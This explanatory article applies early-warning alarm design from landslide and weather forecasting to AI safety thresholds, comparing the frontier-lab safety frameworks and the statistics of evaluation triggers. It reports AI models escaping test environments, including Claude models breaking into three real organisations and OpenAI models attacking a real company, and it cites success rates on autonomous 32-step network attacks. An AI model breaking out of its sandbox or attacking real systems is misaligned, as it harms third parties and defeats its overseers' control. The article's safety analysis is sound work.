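# Alarm design for AI safety: when to act on a predicted hazard before any harm is seen

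## What an alarm for a predicted hazard is, and how it is judged

An alarm for a predicted hazard is a system for acting on a forecast of harm before the harm occurs. Flood warnings and evacuation orders ahead of a hurricane are familiar examples. In AI safety, the actions include adding stronger safeguards to a model, withholding its release and pausing a training run. All of these take time and money, and they do the most good if they start early. Someone therefore has to decide whether to act based on predictions that will sometimes be wrong.

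Disaster agencies have been designing alarms for predicted hazards for much longer than AI developers have. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) defines an early warning system as an integrated system of monitoring, forecasting, risk assessment, communication and preparedness that lets people act in time to reduce the risk. Weather forecasters and landslide researchers have developed ways to judge how well such systems work, and most of their methods apply to AI with little change.

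### Latent capability and enabling condition

The harms at issue usually require both a *latent capability* and an *enabling condition*. A latent capability is something a model can do that would be dangerous in the wrong circumstances, whether or not it has done it yet. An enabling condition is a circumstance the capability needs to cause harm, such as access by a malicious user, an open network path or a failed safeguard.

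Landslides have the same structure. A steep slope with loose soil may stand for decades until heavy rain brings it down. According to the US Geological Survey (USGS), forecasters since the 1980s have relied on maps of susceptible slopes and records of how much rain fell when past slopes failed. They need both because a landslide requires a susceptible slope and enough rain to trigger it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an AI case. Anthropic had set its Claude models exercises in breaking into simulated computer networks to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner. In six runs, the models broke into the real systems of three organisations, using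 basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. The latent capability was the ability to break in, and the enabling condition was the open internet connection, without which the same ability would have done no damage.

Most tests of AI models measure a capability with the condition that enables it to do harm already supplied. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, on a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model, once directed to attack and given network access, completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the Institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. The probability of harm is roughly the probability that the enabling condition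 arises, multiplied by the probability that the capability then does damage. The test provides evidence only about the second probability, because it does not measure how often an attacker will have both the model and access to a network.

The first number often depends on people and organisations. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that risk emerges from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices, not from models alone. Anthropic's misunderstanding with its partner fits that description. The two numbers can also depend on each other. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that models under test at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and attacked a real company, so a sufficiently strong capability can sometimes create its own enabling condition. The comparison with landslides is weak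 here because rain does not create its own enabling condition.

### The parts of an alarm

An alarm has five parts, all of which are present in a landslide warning system on a hillside near Seattle. *Developing Hydro-Meteorological Thresholds for Shallow Landslide Initiation and Early Warning* (Mirus, Morphew and Smith, 2018) used rain gauges and buried moisture probes above a railway line that landslides regularly block.

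The *indicator* is the quantity that someone measures. Near Seattle, the indicators were recent rainfall and soil wetness. For an AI model, the indicator might be a test score or a count of incidents.

The *predictor* is the model or judgement that turns indicators into an estimate of the hazard. Mirus and colleagues plotted each day by soil wetness and rainfall, and found that landslide days clustered where both were high. In AI, the predictor may be only an expert's opinion that a model with a certain test score could do the same thing outside the test.

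The next part is the *trigger rule*, which sets in advance which reading starts which action. On the Seattle graph, the rule is a line, and a day beyond it sets off the warning. AI developers have adopted similar rules. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, describes them as "if-then commitments": if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place. The level of ability named in such a commitment is a *capability threshold*.

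The *action* is whatever the alarm triggers, and it takes time. *Lead time* is the interval between the alarm and the harm it warns of. Mirus and colleagues gained a day of lead time by including the next 24 hours of forecast rain in the rainfall reading. They could not do the same with soil wetness, which is much harder to forecast.

The last part of an alarm is the *rule for standing down*, which designers can easily forget. Older warning rules for Seattle used only rainfall, including the total over the preceding 15 days. That total stays high for a while after a storm, so warnings continued well after the threat had passed. During a two-day lull between storms in late January 2016, the newer rules, which included soil wetness, reflected the drop in danger, but the rainfall-only rule did not. A developer that pauses a training run similarly has to decide what reading would justify restarting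 it. An all-clear also needs to expire. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings on AI companies state their assumptions and lapse automatically once a key assumption no longer holds.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Each time the rule looks at a case there are four possible outcomes.

| | Harm would follow if nobody acted | No harm would follow |
|---|---|---|
| **The alarm sounds** | Hit | False alarm |
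| **The alarm stays silent** | Miss | Correct silence |

Two rates summarise the table. The *hit rate* is the share of real hazards on which the rule fires, or hits divided by the total of hits and misses. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases on which it fires, or false alarms divided by the total of false alarms and correct silences. The false alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that turn out to be false, but the two can differ greatly.

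If a predictor outputs a number, such as a probability, someone has to choose the threshold at which the alarm sounds, and each threshold gives a different trigger rule. A lower threshold catches more real hazards but also sets off more false alarms. The *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. A perfect predictor reaches the top left corner, where the rule catches every hazard and never gives a false alarm. Random guessing gives the diagonal, where the two rates are equal.

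Mirus and colleagues report that a strict rule caught 71% of landslide days with a false alarm rate of 2%, while a loose rule caught 94% with a false alarm rate of 11%. Both rules were tested over the same period of about 650 days, 2.6% of which had landslides. These figures imply that the strict rule raised an alarm on about 22 days, about 12 of which had landslides, and the loose rule on about 86 days, about 16 of which had landslides. The loose rule therefore caught about four more landslide days but raised about 60 more false alarms. The rules also add up rain and wetness over different numbers of days, so they differ in more than one threshold. Whether the loose rule is worth the extra false alarms depends on the costs of a landslide and of a day of precautions, which the ROC curve does not include.

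Choosing a different point on the curve does not improve the curve itself. In another landslide study, *Improving predictive power of physically based rainfall-induced shallow landslide models* (2013), cutting the false alarm rate from 38% to 12% also cut the hit rate from 71% to 41%. The strict Seattle rule had the same 71% hit rate with a false alarm rate of only 2%. The sites and methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how much the quality of the predictor can matter. A better curve usually comes from a better indicator. Mirus and colleagues score their rules by dividing the hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. The best earlier rule for Seattle, which used rain alone, scored 0.11. Replacing the 15-day rainfall total with soil wetness over the same period raised the score to 0.21, and further refinements raised it to 0.44.

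These scores probably overstate somewhat how well the rules would perform. The researchers used the rain that actually fell instead of forecasts, which amounts to assuming perfect forecasts, and they chose the best rules using the same record they scored them on. This is *local validation*, testing a predictor only in the setting where it was built or first used. *Transfer* is how well a predictor's accuracy holds in a setting where nobody has validated it. When the researchers repeated the exercise in Portland, a few hours' drive away, the best strict rule added up rain and wetness over different numbers of days than the original one did.

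### Why most alarms for a rare hazard are false

How much to trust an alarm depends heavily on the *base rate*, which is how often the hazard occurs among the cases the rule examines. Suppose a rule with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% examines 1,000 cases, of which 10 are real hazards. It catches 9 of the 10 hazards but also fires on about 50 of the 990 harmless cases. About 15% of its alarms are therefore correct (9 of about 59).

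False alarms outnumber true ones here, even though the detector is working properly, because there are 99 harmless cases for every dangerous one and the detector flags a small share of those harmless cases. If 100 of the 1,000 cases were hazards, the same rule would produce 90 true alarms and 45 false ones, so two alarms in three would be right. The USGS gives a real figure of this kind for Seattle, where the chance of a landslide is between 10% and 70% when rainfall exceeds the established thresholds.

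In AI the base rate can be far lower. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six harmful ones. If an automatic monitor had caught all six and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would have produced about 1,410 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in 200 would have been right.

### When a doubtful alarm is still worth acting on

An alarm that is usually false can still be worth heeding, because a missed hazard may do far more harm than a false alarm. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson sets out the standard model, which forecasters at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts use to judge whether a forecast is worth having.

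Suppose that precautions cost C and fully prevent a loss of L. Now consider only those occasions on which the probability of harm has some particular value q. Acting costs C every time. Not acting costs nothing when the event stays away and L when it comes, so the average cost of not acting is q times L. Acting is therefore cheaper whenever C is less than qL, which is the same as saying:

act when q > C/L.

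The ratio C/L is the *action threshold*, the probability of harm above which acting costs less than waiting. If precautions cost 2 and the loss would be 100, the action threshold is 2%. About 15% of the alarms in the example above are correct, well over 2%, so they are worth acting on even though most are false.

Over all 1,000 cases, someone who never acts suffers 10 losses of 100, for a total of 1,000. Someone who always acts spends 2 each time, for a total of 2,000. Someone who acts only on the alarm takes about 58 precautions and suffers one miss, for a total of roughly 217. The alarm is useful because it divides the cases into a group with a 15% chance of harm and a group with a chance of about 0.1%, and the action threshold lies between the two. If precautions cost 20 instead of 2, the threshold would be 20%, and the same alarm would be useless, despite being just as accurate, because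 both groups would fall below the threshold.

Richardson found this effect in real forecasts. With a yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead, users whose cost-loss ratio was about 0.3 got up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, while users whose ratio was below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. He argues that forecasters should publish the probability and let each user apply their own threshold. The ratios he cites from businesses are mostly low: 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. With ratios this low, people in these trades should act even on warnings that will usually prove false.

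The rule depends on trustworthy probabilities. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. If a predictor reports 1% in cases where the true frequency is 5%, a user with a 2% threshold will wait when they ought to act. Weather forecasters can correct such errors using long records of past forecasts and outcomes, but no comparable record exists for a harm that has happened rarely or never.

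The model also makes the strong assumptions that the action is fully effective and that the user cares only about average cost over many occasions. It leaves out harmful effects that build up over repeated alarms, such as people ceasing to believe them. It also requires L, the loss, to be a number. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, note that the loss need not be money and may include human suffering, but they accept that the calculation cannot start until somebody has put a value on it. For a catastrophe caused by AI, people disagree about L by very large factors, and the action threshold changes with L.

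### Why acting early removes the usual feedback

Palmer and Richardson suggest that users of weather forecasts can look back after a season and check whether the forecasts were valuable in making decisions. They can do this because protecting against the weather does not change it. A town that grits its roads can still see the next morning whether ice formed, and if it didn't, the town can record the alarm as false.

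Many precautions in AI safety prevent the predicted event itself, not just the loss it would cause. Suppose a developer withholds a model because tests suggest that criminals could use it to attack hospitals, and no attack follows. The alarm may have been correct and the precaution may have worked, or there may never have been an attack coming. Neither the developer nor anyone else can tell which from the absence of an attack.

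Acting on every alarm makes it impossible to tell hits from false alarms in the two-by-two table. Only the bottom row, where the alarm stayed silent and nobody acted, still provides evidence. In the example with 1,000 cases, a good alarm misses 1 hazard, while an alarm that sounded equally often but at random would miss about 9. Someone who knew to expect about 10 hazards could tell the two alarms apart by counting the misses. But this requires knowing the base rate beforehand and having many cases, and neither is likely to be available for new kinds of harm from AI.

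Even misses can go unnoticed. Claude models had broken into three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them by the time it published its account, and neither had detected the intrusion. Without Anthropic's own review, these cases might well have looked like correct silences.

Some actions preserve more evidence than others. A tester who cuts the internet connection but lets the exercise continue can still see whether the model tries to reach outside systems, which cancelling the exercise would prevent. An attempt is not the same as a harm, so this evidence is still incomplete. Alarms are also hard to defend politically, because everyone can see the disruption from a pause or a withheld release but not the harm it may have prevented. Repeated successful alarms can therefore look just like mistakes.

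People who work on AI safety disagree about what should trigger action under these conditions. Some would act as soon as a model shows the dangerous capability, whatever the circumstances. Others would estimate the risk from capability and circumstances together, and act when it passes a *risk threshold*, a stated limit on the likelihood and size of harm. A third group would act in response to observed incidents and near misses. A fourth would not wait for an alarm, and would instead require developers to produce evidence of safety before they go ahead.

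## First view: act when the dangerous capability appears

Holden Karnofsky gave the fullest early account of the first view. He helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer on them in 2024.

### Tripwires

Karnofsky calls the capability that triggers an if-then commitment a *tripwire*. In his main example, the tripwire is a model's ability to coach a malicious person until they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. If a model has this ability, its developer must reliably prevent even determined users from getting such advice from it, and must make it very unlikely that terrorists could obtain its weights (the numbers, produced by training, that are needed to run it). A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor keep a copy of it.

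People with very different forecasts can sign the same commitment without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is, which is part of its appeal. Someone who thinks the capability will arrive next year expects safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to fund little beyond testing.

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) looks for capabilities that pose a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. The damage must also stay high after society has reacted. Help with fraud may fail this test, since banks could respond to early incidents by spending more on detection. The safeguards must also be hard to put in place, because a developer can adopt a quick, cheap safeguard as soon as the risk looks at all plausible, without needing a tripwire.

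He also expected the usual tests to stop being informative. In 2024, evaluators mostly set models tasks far easier than the tripwire. Failing such a task shows that a model is a long way from the tripwire, but passing shows little. Karnofsky therefore proposes *limit evals*, the hardest tests that are practical to run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passes might still be harmless in the real world, but nobody would have a practical way to find out. He argues that developers should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act accordingly.

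### Why not wait for the circumstances

A developer can measure a capability before release and on its own schedule, but the enabling condition depends mostly on other people and can change overnight. Karnofsky's primer discusses jailbreaks, patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its own rules. If someone publishes a new jailbreak, a model that refused to help attackers on Monday may help them on Tuesday, even though its capabilities have not changed. Theft of the weights is worse, since anyone who holds them can undo the training that made the model refuse, and the developer cannot take them back. An alarm triggered only by a jailbreak or theft would come too late for most precautions.

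Those precautions are also slow to build. The primer quotes Anthropic as saying that its security and other teams had to sharply increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next class of models. If safeguards take a year to build and someone can jailbreak a model in an afternoon, designers need a warning sign that appears long before the harm. Capability is the most likely candidate among the things a developer can observe.

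Past experience is of limited help with new hazards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says in a footnote that earlier deployments teach the company about existing risks, but that new kinds of risk may require significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. One of its criteria for tracking a capability closely is that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A developer that waits to see such a harm before acting has to accept the first occurrence.

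### How three developers set their triggers

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research organisation METR compared 12 published safety policies and found capability thresholds in 9 of them. The three best-known policies set their triggers quite differently.

OpenAI's framework sets two capability levels, *High* and *Critical*, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model is High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a high-level goal. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well.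 Version 2 of the framework did not specify the Critical safeguards, and committed OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified them.

The predictor here is a committee's judgement, informed by test scores, and no score sets off these measures by itself. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that may mean the model has crossed a level. The committee, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results, can order deeper testing by experts, and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. The framework leans towards early action. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding better ways to get results out of it. It also starts work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a level, before any formal finding.

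This version dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced plans to update it. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, says the company was still working on a framework to codify its safeguards for training. OpenAI's posts under its *Safety* heading from 7 October to 9 November do not include a revised version.

Google DeepMind's triggers are its *Critical Capability Levels*, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. The latest version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* is 3.1 (Google DeepMind, April 2026). DeepMind tests for these levels with "early warning evaluations", which have an *alert threshold* somewhere below the critical level, according to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, an outside summary of the previous version. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies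 safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

The gap between an alert threshold and the critical level is a *safety buffer*. Karnofsky recommends one so that a commitment can take effect when tests suggest that the tripwire is near, rather than only once the capability is plainly there. The buffer must be wide enough to cover the progress developers make between tests, plus the progress they make while building safeguards. It must also allow for tests that understate what a model can do. A wider buffer gives more lead time but causes more alarms for models that never reach the critical level.

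DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on expected harm as well as capability. In version 3.0 it referred to help with attacks that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale", so someone has to estimate harm to decide whether a model has crossed it. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without crossing DeepMind's threshold. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the latest changes but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

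Anthropic's policy has moved furthest from fixed tests. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) describes a buffer in the policy at that time, which required stronger safeguards for a new Claude model unless it was sufficiently below a threshold. The April 2026 version has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. According to Anterola and colleagues, it no longer names in advance the tests that would show a model has crossed them. It calls for a compelling argument that the model does not significantly raise the chance of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. It postponed setting one in an earlier version, then dropped the category in February 2026.

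### Acting on "cannot rule out"

Test results often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. A developer can act only when the evidence shows that the model has the dangerous capability, or act unless the evidence shows that it does not. The two policies lead to different decisions only for models between the very weak and the very strong. Under the second policy, the "cannot rule out" rule, the developer deliberately accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangerous models.

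Suppose evaluators think there is a 15% chance that a model has the dangerous capability. The first policy does nothing, while the second adds safeguards, even though the model will lack the capability in 85% of such cases. The second policy may still be better, depending on the action threshold, which applies to the chance of harm rather than the chance of the capability. If a model with the capability and no safeguards would lead to a catastrophe one time in ten, the chance of harm is 1.5%, and the safeguards are worth having only if their burden is less than 1.5% of the loss they would prevent. The phrase "cannot rule out" also specifies no probability. Evaluators can use it truthfully whether they think the chance of the capability is 1% or 40%, so two developers with the same rule may behave very differently.

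Anthropic acted on this basis in May 2025, when it applied its ASL-3 safeguards, which are stronger protections against misuse and theft of the weights, to Claude Opus 4. It treated the model as having crossed the lower chemical and biological threshold, and called the judgement provisional and precautionary. Later that year, OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as High in biology, though it said it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. It did the same with GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

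Developers have found it hard to settle such cases afterwards. When Anthropic kept the rating for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, the provisional precaution had lasted eleven months without a firm finding either way. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission in the Opus 4.7 system card, the safety document published with the model, that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold".

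On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it released that September, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion. It tightened security around the model, paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and began monitoring all of the model's activity as an agent.

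The precautions were expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold for longer. The new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. OpenAI was responding both to the Astra alarm and to the incident in which its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The monitoring had its own "cannot rule out" rule. OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false positive.

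On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 newer flaws in V8, a widely used browser component. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, and found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system. OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger safeguards and restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

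The August alarm was therefore right about the capability, and acting on it gained OpenAI more than three weeks. Nobody can know whether it was also a hit, because OpenAI took the precautions. The confirmation also involved some judgement, since the threshold refers to "many" well-defended critical systems and the published evidence consists of a few examples. A strict reading of version 2 would have required OpenAI to stop all development of Astra until it had specified the Critical safeguards. Instead, OpenAI held back parts of the work and continued on a smaller scale under stricter controls.

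OpenAI has since proposed that the whole industry adopt such triggers. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each shared capability threshold, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The main indicator would be perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

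### A shared floor and the arithmetic of ten trials

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum cyber-capability trigger that outsiders could check. It uses the 32-step simulated attack from the AI Security Institute's test of Mythos Preview. Evaluators would run a model a number of times fixed in advance, with the same supporting software and a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). If the model's rate of completing all 32 steps is distinguishable from zero, its developer would have to add safeguards.

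They chose zero because no model before 2026 had completed the attack, and because someone would have to justify any other number, such as 5%. This is the lowest level in a series, and higher levels concern finding and exploiting new software flaws, and breaking into well-defended networks without human help.

To define "distinguishable from zero", they use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed count. For k successes in n trials, the lower end of the usual 95% interval is the rate p at which

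P(k or more successes in n trials) = 0.025.

Two completions in ten trials give an interval from about 3% to 56%. The trigger fires when the lower end is above zero, so that the decision does not depend on a single noisy result.

In practice, the condition means acting after any single success, so the interval adds no protection against one lucky run. A model with a true success rate of zero never succeeds, so the probability in the equation is 0 when p is 0. If there has been at least one success, p must be above zero to raise that probability to 0.025. The lower end of the interval is 0.25% after one success in 10 trials and 0.0025% after one in 1,000.

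To protect against lucky runs, a rule would have to require the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed some positive rate. If that rate were 5%, a model would need three completions in ten attempts to trigger the alarm, because two give a lower end of 2.5%. But this rule would miss a model with a true success rate of 20% about 68% of the time.

Even the single-success rule misses many capable models when there are few trials. If a model's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails all n independent trials and doesn't trigger the alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ.

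| True success rate | Silent after 10 trials | Silent after 30 trials | Silent after 60 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 5% |
| 20% | 11% | 0.1% | almost never |

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, evaluators need 14 trials if the true success rate is 20%, 59 if it is 5% and 299 if it is 1%. How strict the floor is therefore depends largely on the number of trials. A developer that wanted to avoid the trigger could run only three trials on a model with a 20% success rate, and about half the time all three would fail. A shared floor therefore needs to include a minimum number of trials that applies to every developer.

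The same calculation weakens one reason for setting the threshold at zero. Anterola and colleagues list success rates below 5% for several models that never completed the attack in 10 or 15 runs. But zero successes in 10 runs is compatible with a true success rate as high as 31%, and zero in 15 with a rate as high as 22%. Claude Opus 4.6, which failed all ten of its runs, may already have had a meaningful chance of success. It was probably weaker than the models that later succeeded, since it completed 16 steps on average and they completed 22, but ten runs are too few to show that the ability first appeared with the next generation.

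The published scores for the successful models are also imprecise. Anterola and colleagues, citing OpenAI's system card, report that GPT-5.5 completed two of ten runs. Other accounts give three, but either score is enough to set off the trigger. For Mythos Preview, they use a later result of six in ten instead of the three in ten that the Institute first reported. That difference may be due to chance, since two batches of ten runs from a model with a true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time.

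Acting after one success can be sensible because software makes attempts easy to repeat, so even a low success rate is worth catching. If real networks behaved like the simulated one, an attacker who made 20 attempts with a model that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 64% chance of getting in at least once. This is a better defence of the rule than the interval. A single success might still be misleading, for instance if the model had seen the solution in training or the scoring was faulty. More trials would tend to repeat the same error, so someone has to read the record of the successful run. A developer could add the cheaper safeguards at once and decide on the expensive ones after that check.

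Test results also depend on the token budget. Models kept improving as evaluators allowed them more tokens, with gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million and no sign of levelling off. A model that fails every run at 100 million tokens may succeed for an attacker who chooses to allow it a billion.

In April 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and introduced safeguards under its framework. Mythos Preview scored higher on the same test but triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, because that policy had no cyber threshold. The proposed shared floor would have required stronger safeguards for both models. But Anterola and colleagues published the proposal in July, after the leading models had crossed the floor, so it gives no lead time for those models. It could still give some for developers who are further behind.

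The average number of steps completed would give an earlier signal. It rose from 11 for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 16 for Opus 4.6 in February and 22 for Mythos Preview in April, or just over two steps a month. A developer that tested every two months and needed three months to build safeguards would have to start about five months, or 11 steps, ahead. To be ready for a model that averaged 22, it would have had to start in November 2025, when its models averaged 11. The trend comes from three models, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that an alert threshold on partial progress would be more useful than waiting for the first completed attack.

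### The objection that capability overstates risk

Critics of the first view object that most capable models will not cause a disaster. The 32-step test measures a capability that could enable harm, so an alarm based on it will go off for many models that criminals never get to use or could not use successfully. Some harms also require physical skills and materials that a model cannot provide.

Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons is a severe example of this problem. In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic wrote that many existing models already meet a literal reading of the threshold because they give "significant help" to people trying to make such weapons. It added that this reading does not match the risks its policy is meant to address, and that it would probably revise the wording. An alarm that sounds for nearly every current model has a perfect hit rate, but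 the developer can't use it to decide which models need more protection.

The risk also depends on how a developer releases a model. Anterola and colleagues estimate from expected harm that the most capable models pose an unacceptable risk when available to the public, and that the same models fall clearly within the acceptable range only when they stay inside the company.

Supporters of the first view reply that a trigger usually leads to safeguards rather than a ban on the model. These safeguards deal with the circumstances by controlling who can use the model, watching for misuse and protecting the weights. In OpenAI's framework, for example, a capability finding leads to a second review of how harm could happen in the planned deployment and whether the safeguards are good enough. On this view, a developer has to examine the circumstances closely once the capability appears, and then choose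 the protection they require. Karnofsky's criteria also partly address the complaint about false alarms, because they exclude capabilities whose harm society could contain. The problem with Anthropic's threshold may be its wording, which a stricter description of the capability could fix.

The reply is persuasive when the action is a safeguard that most users will hardly notice, but weaker when the action is itself expensive, such as halting training, or when safeguards interfere with legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate tasks, including network defense.

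This view also makes it hard to decide when to end an alarm, because a model, unlike a hillside drying out after rain, does not become less dangerous while its developer waits. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August because it had put new safety and security requirements in place, and four days later it confirmed that Astra was as dangerous as it had feared. Capability alone had triggered the alarm, but the decision to resume depended on the enabling conditions.

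## Second view: act on estimated risk

Supporters of the second view want to consider the enabling conditions when deciding whether to raise the alarm, not only when deciding whether to end it. A model that can break into company networks is a much smaller hazard if only a few vetted security firms can use it under supervision than if anyone can download its weights.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue for acting on estimated risk. They observe that companies setting capability thresholds mostly ask whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and seldom ask how likely that harm is. They argue that leaving out likelihood can make a threshold too strict.

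### Limits on risk in other industries

Older industries already set limits of this kind. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the UK nuclear industry, the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, many regulators require operators to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

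A limit for AI might be that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a given size by more than a set number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues want the increase stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Limits in a common unit also let a developer compare hazards. Without a common unit, the developer may set thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons that allow very different amounts of risk without intending to.

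No calculation settles what the risk limit should be. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, UK rules on transporting dangerous substances allow a chance of 1 in a million per year, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels allow only 1 in 100 billion. The limit also depends on how many dangers it covers. US regulators of rocket launches once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers, and later switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. A limit on one kind of cyberattack should similarly be lower than a limit on all kinds combined.

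### Why they would not use risk alone

Koessler and colleagues still do not recommend basing decisions solely on risk estimates. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about attackers. A developer that may release a model only if the estimated risk is low also has a reason to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes that easy. Having different assessors estimate different steps of an attack would help somewhat.

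They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then map the paths from a capability to harm and look for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit unless the developer added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold. As under the first view, the alarm then depends on capability tests, which are more reliable than risk estimates. But the threshold now has a stated reason behind it.

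Even then, Koessler and colleagues would use the risk estimate as only one input to the threshold, along with expert judgement and ordinary principles of safe design. They would give it more weight if such estimates became more reliable. A developer could also respond directly to a high risk estimate without halting, for example by running more tests or notifying its board or regulator.

### From attempts to expected harm

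Anterola and colleagues try to calculate the risk that goes with a capability in the case of cyberattacks. They divide cybercrime into ten kinds, from mass phishing to attacks on national infrastructure. For each kind,

expected harm per year = attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume that without AI there would be 50,000 attempts a year, half of which would succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion a year. The ten kinds together come to $500 billion, an outside estimate of the yearly damage from cybercrime worldwide.

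The chance of success can itself be a product. An attacker has to get in, run code, gain higher privileges, move through the network, collect data, extract it and profit from it. If each number below is the chance of completing a stage given that all the earlier ones succeeded, the chance of completing the whole attack is

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.084.

This product can never exceed its smallest factor. If a model made every stage certain except running code, the attacker would still have only a 50% chance of success. Alternative routes within a stage raise that stage's probability. If phishing has a 40% chance of getting an attacker in and a software flaw independently has a 30% chance, an attacker who tries both has a 58% chance of getting in.

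The next step is to subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. In their main calculation, Anterola and colleagues do this by counting only the extra attempts that AI makes possible. For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, they assume 10% more ransomware attempts on large companies, with 60% of them succeeding:

5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion.

The 60% is the model's success rate in only ten trials of the 32-step simulated attack. The calculation does not include any effect of the model on existing attackers. If the model also raised their success rate from 50% to 60%, the extra harm would be $32 billion.

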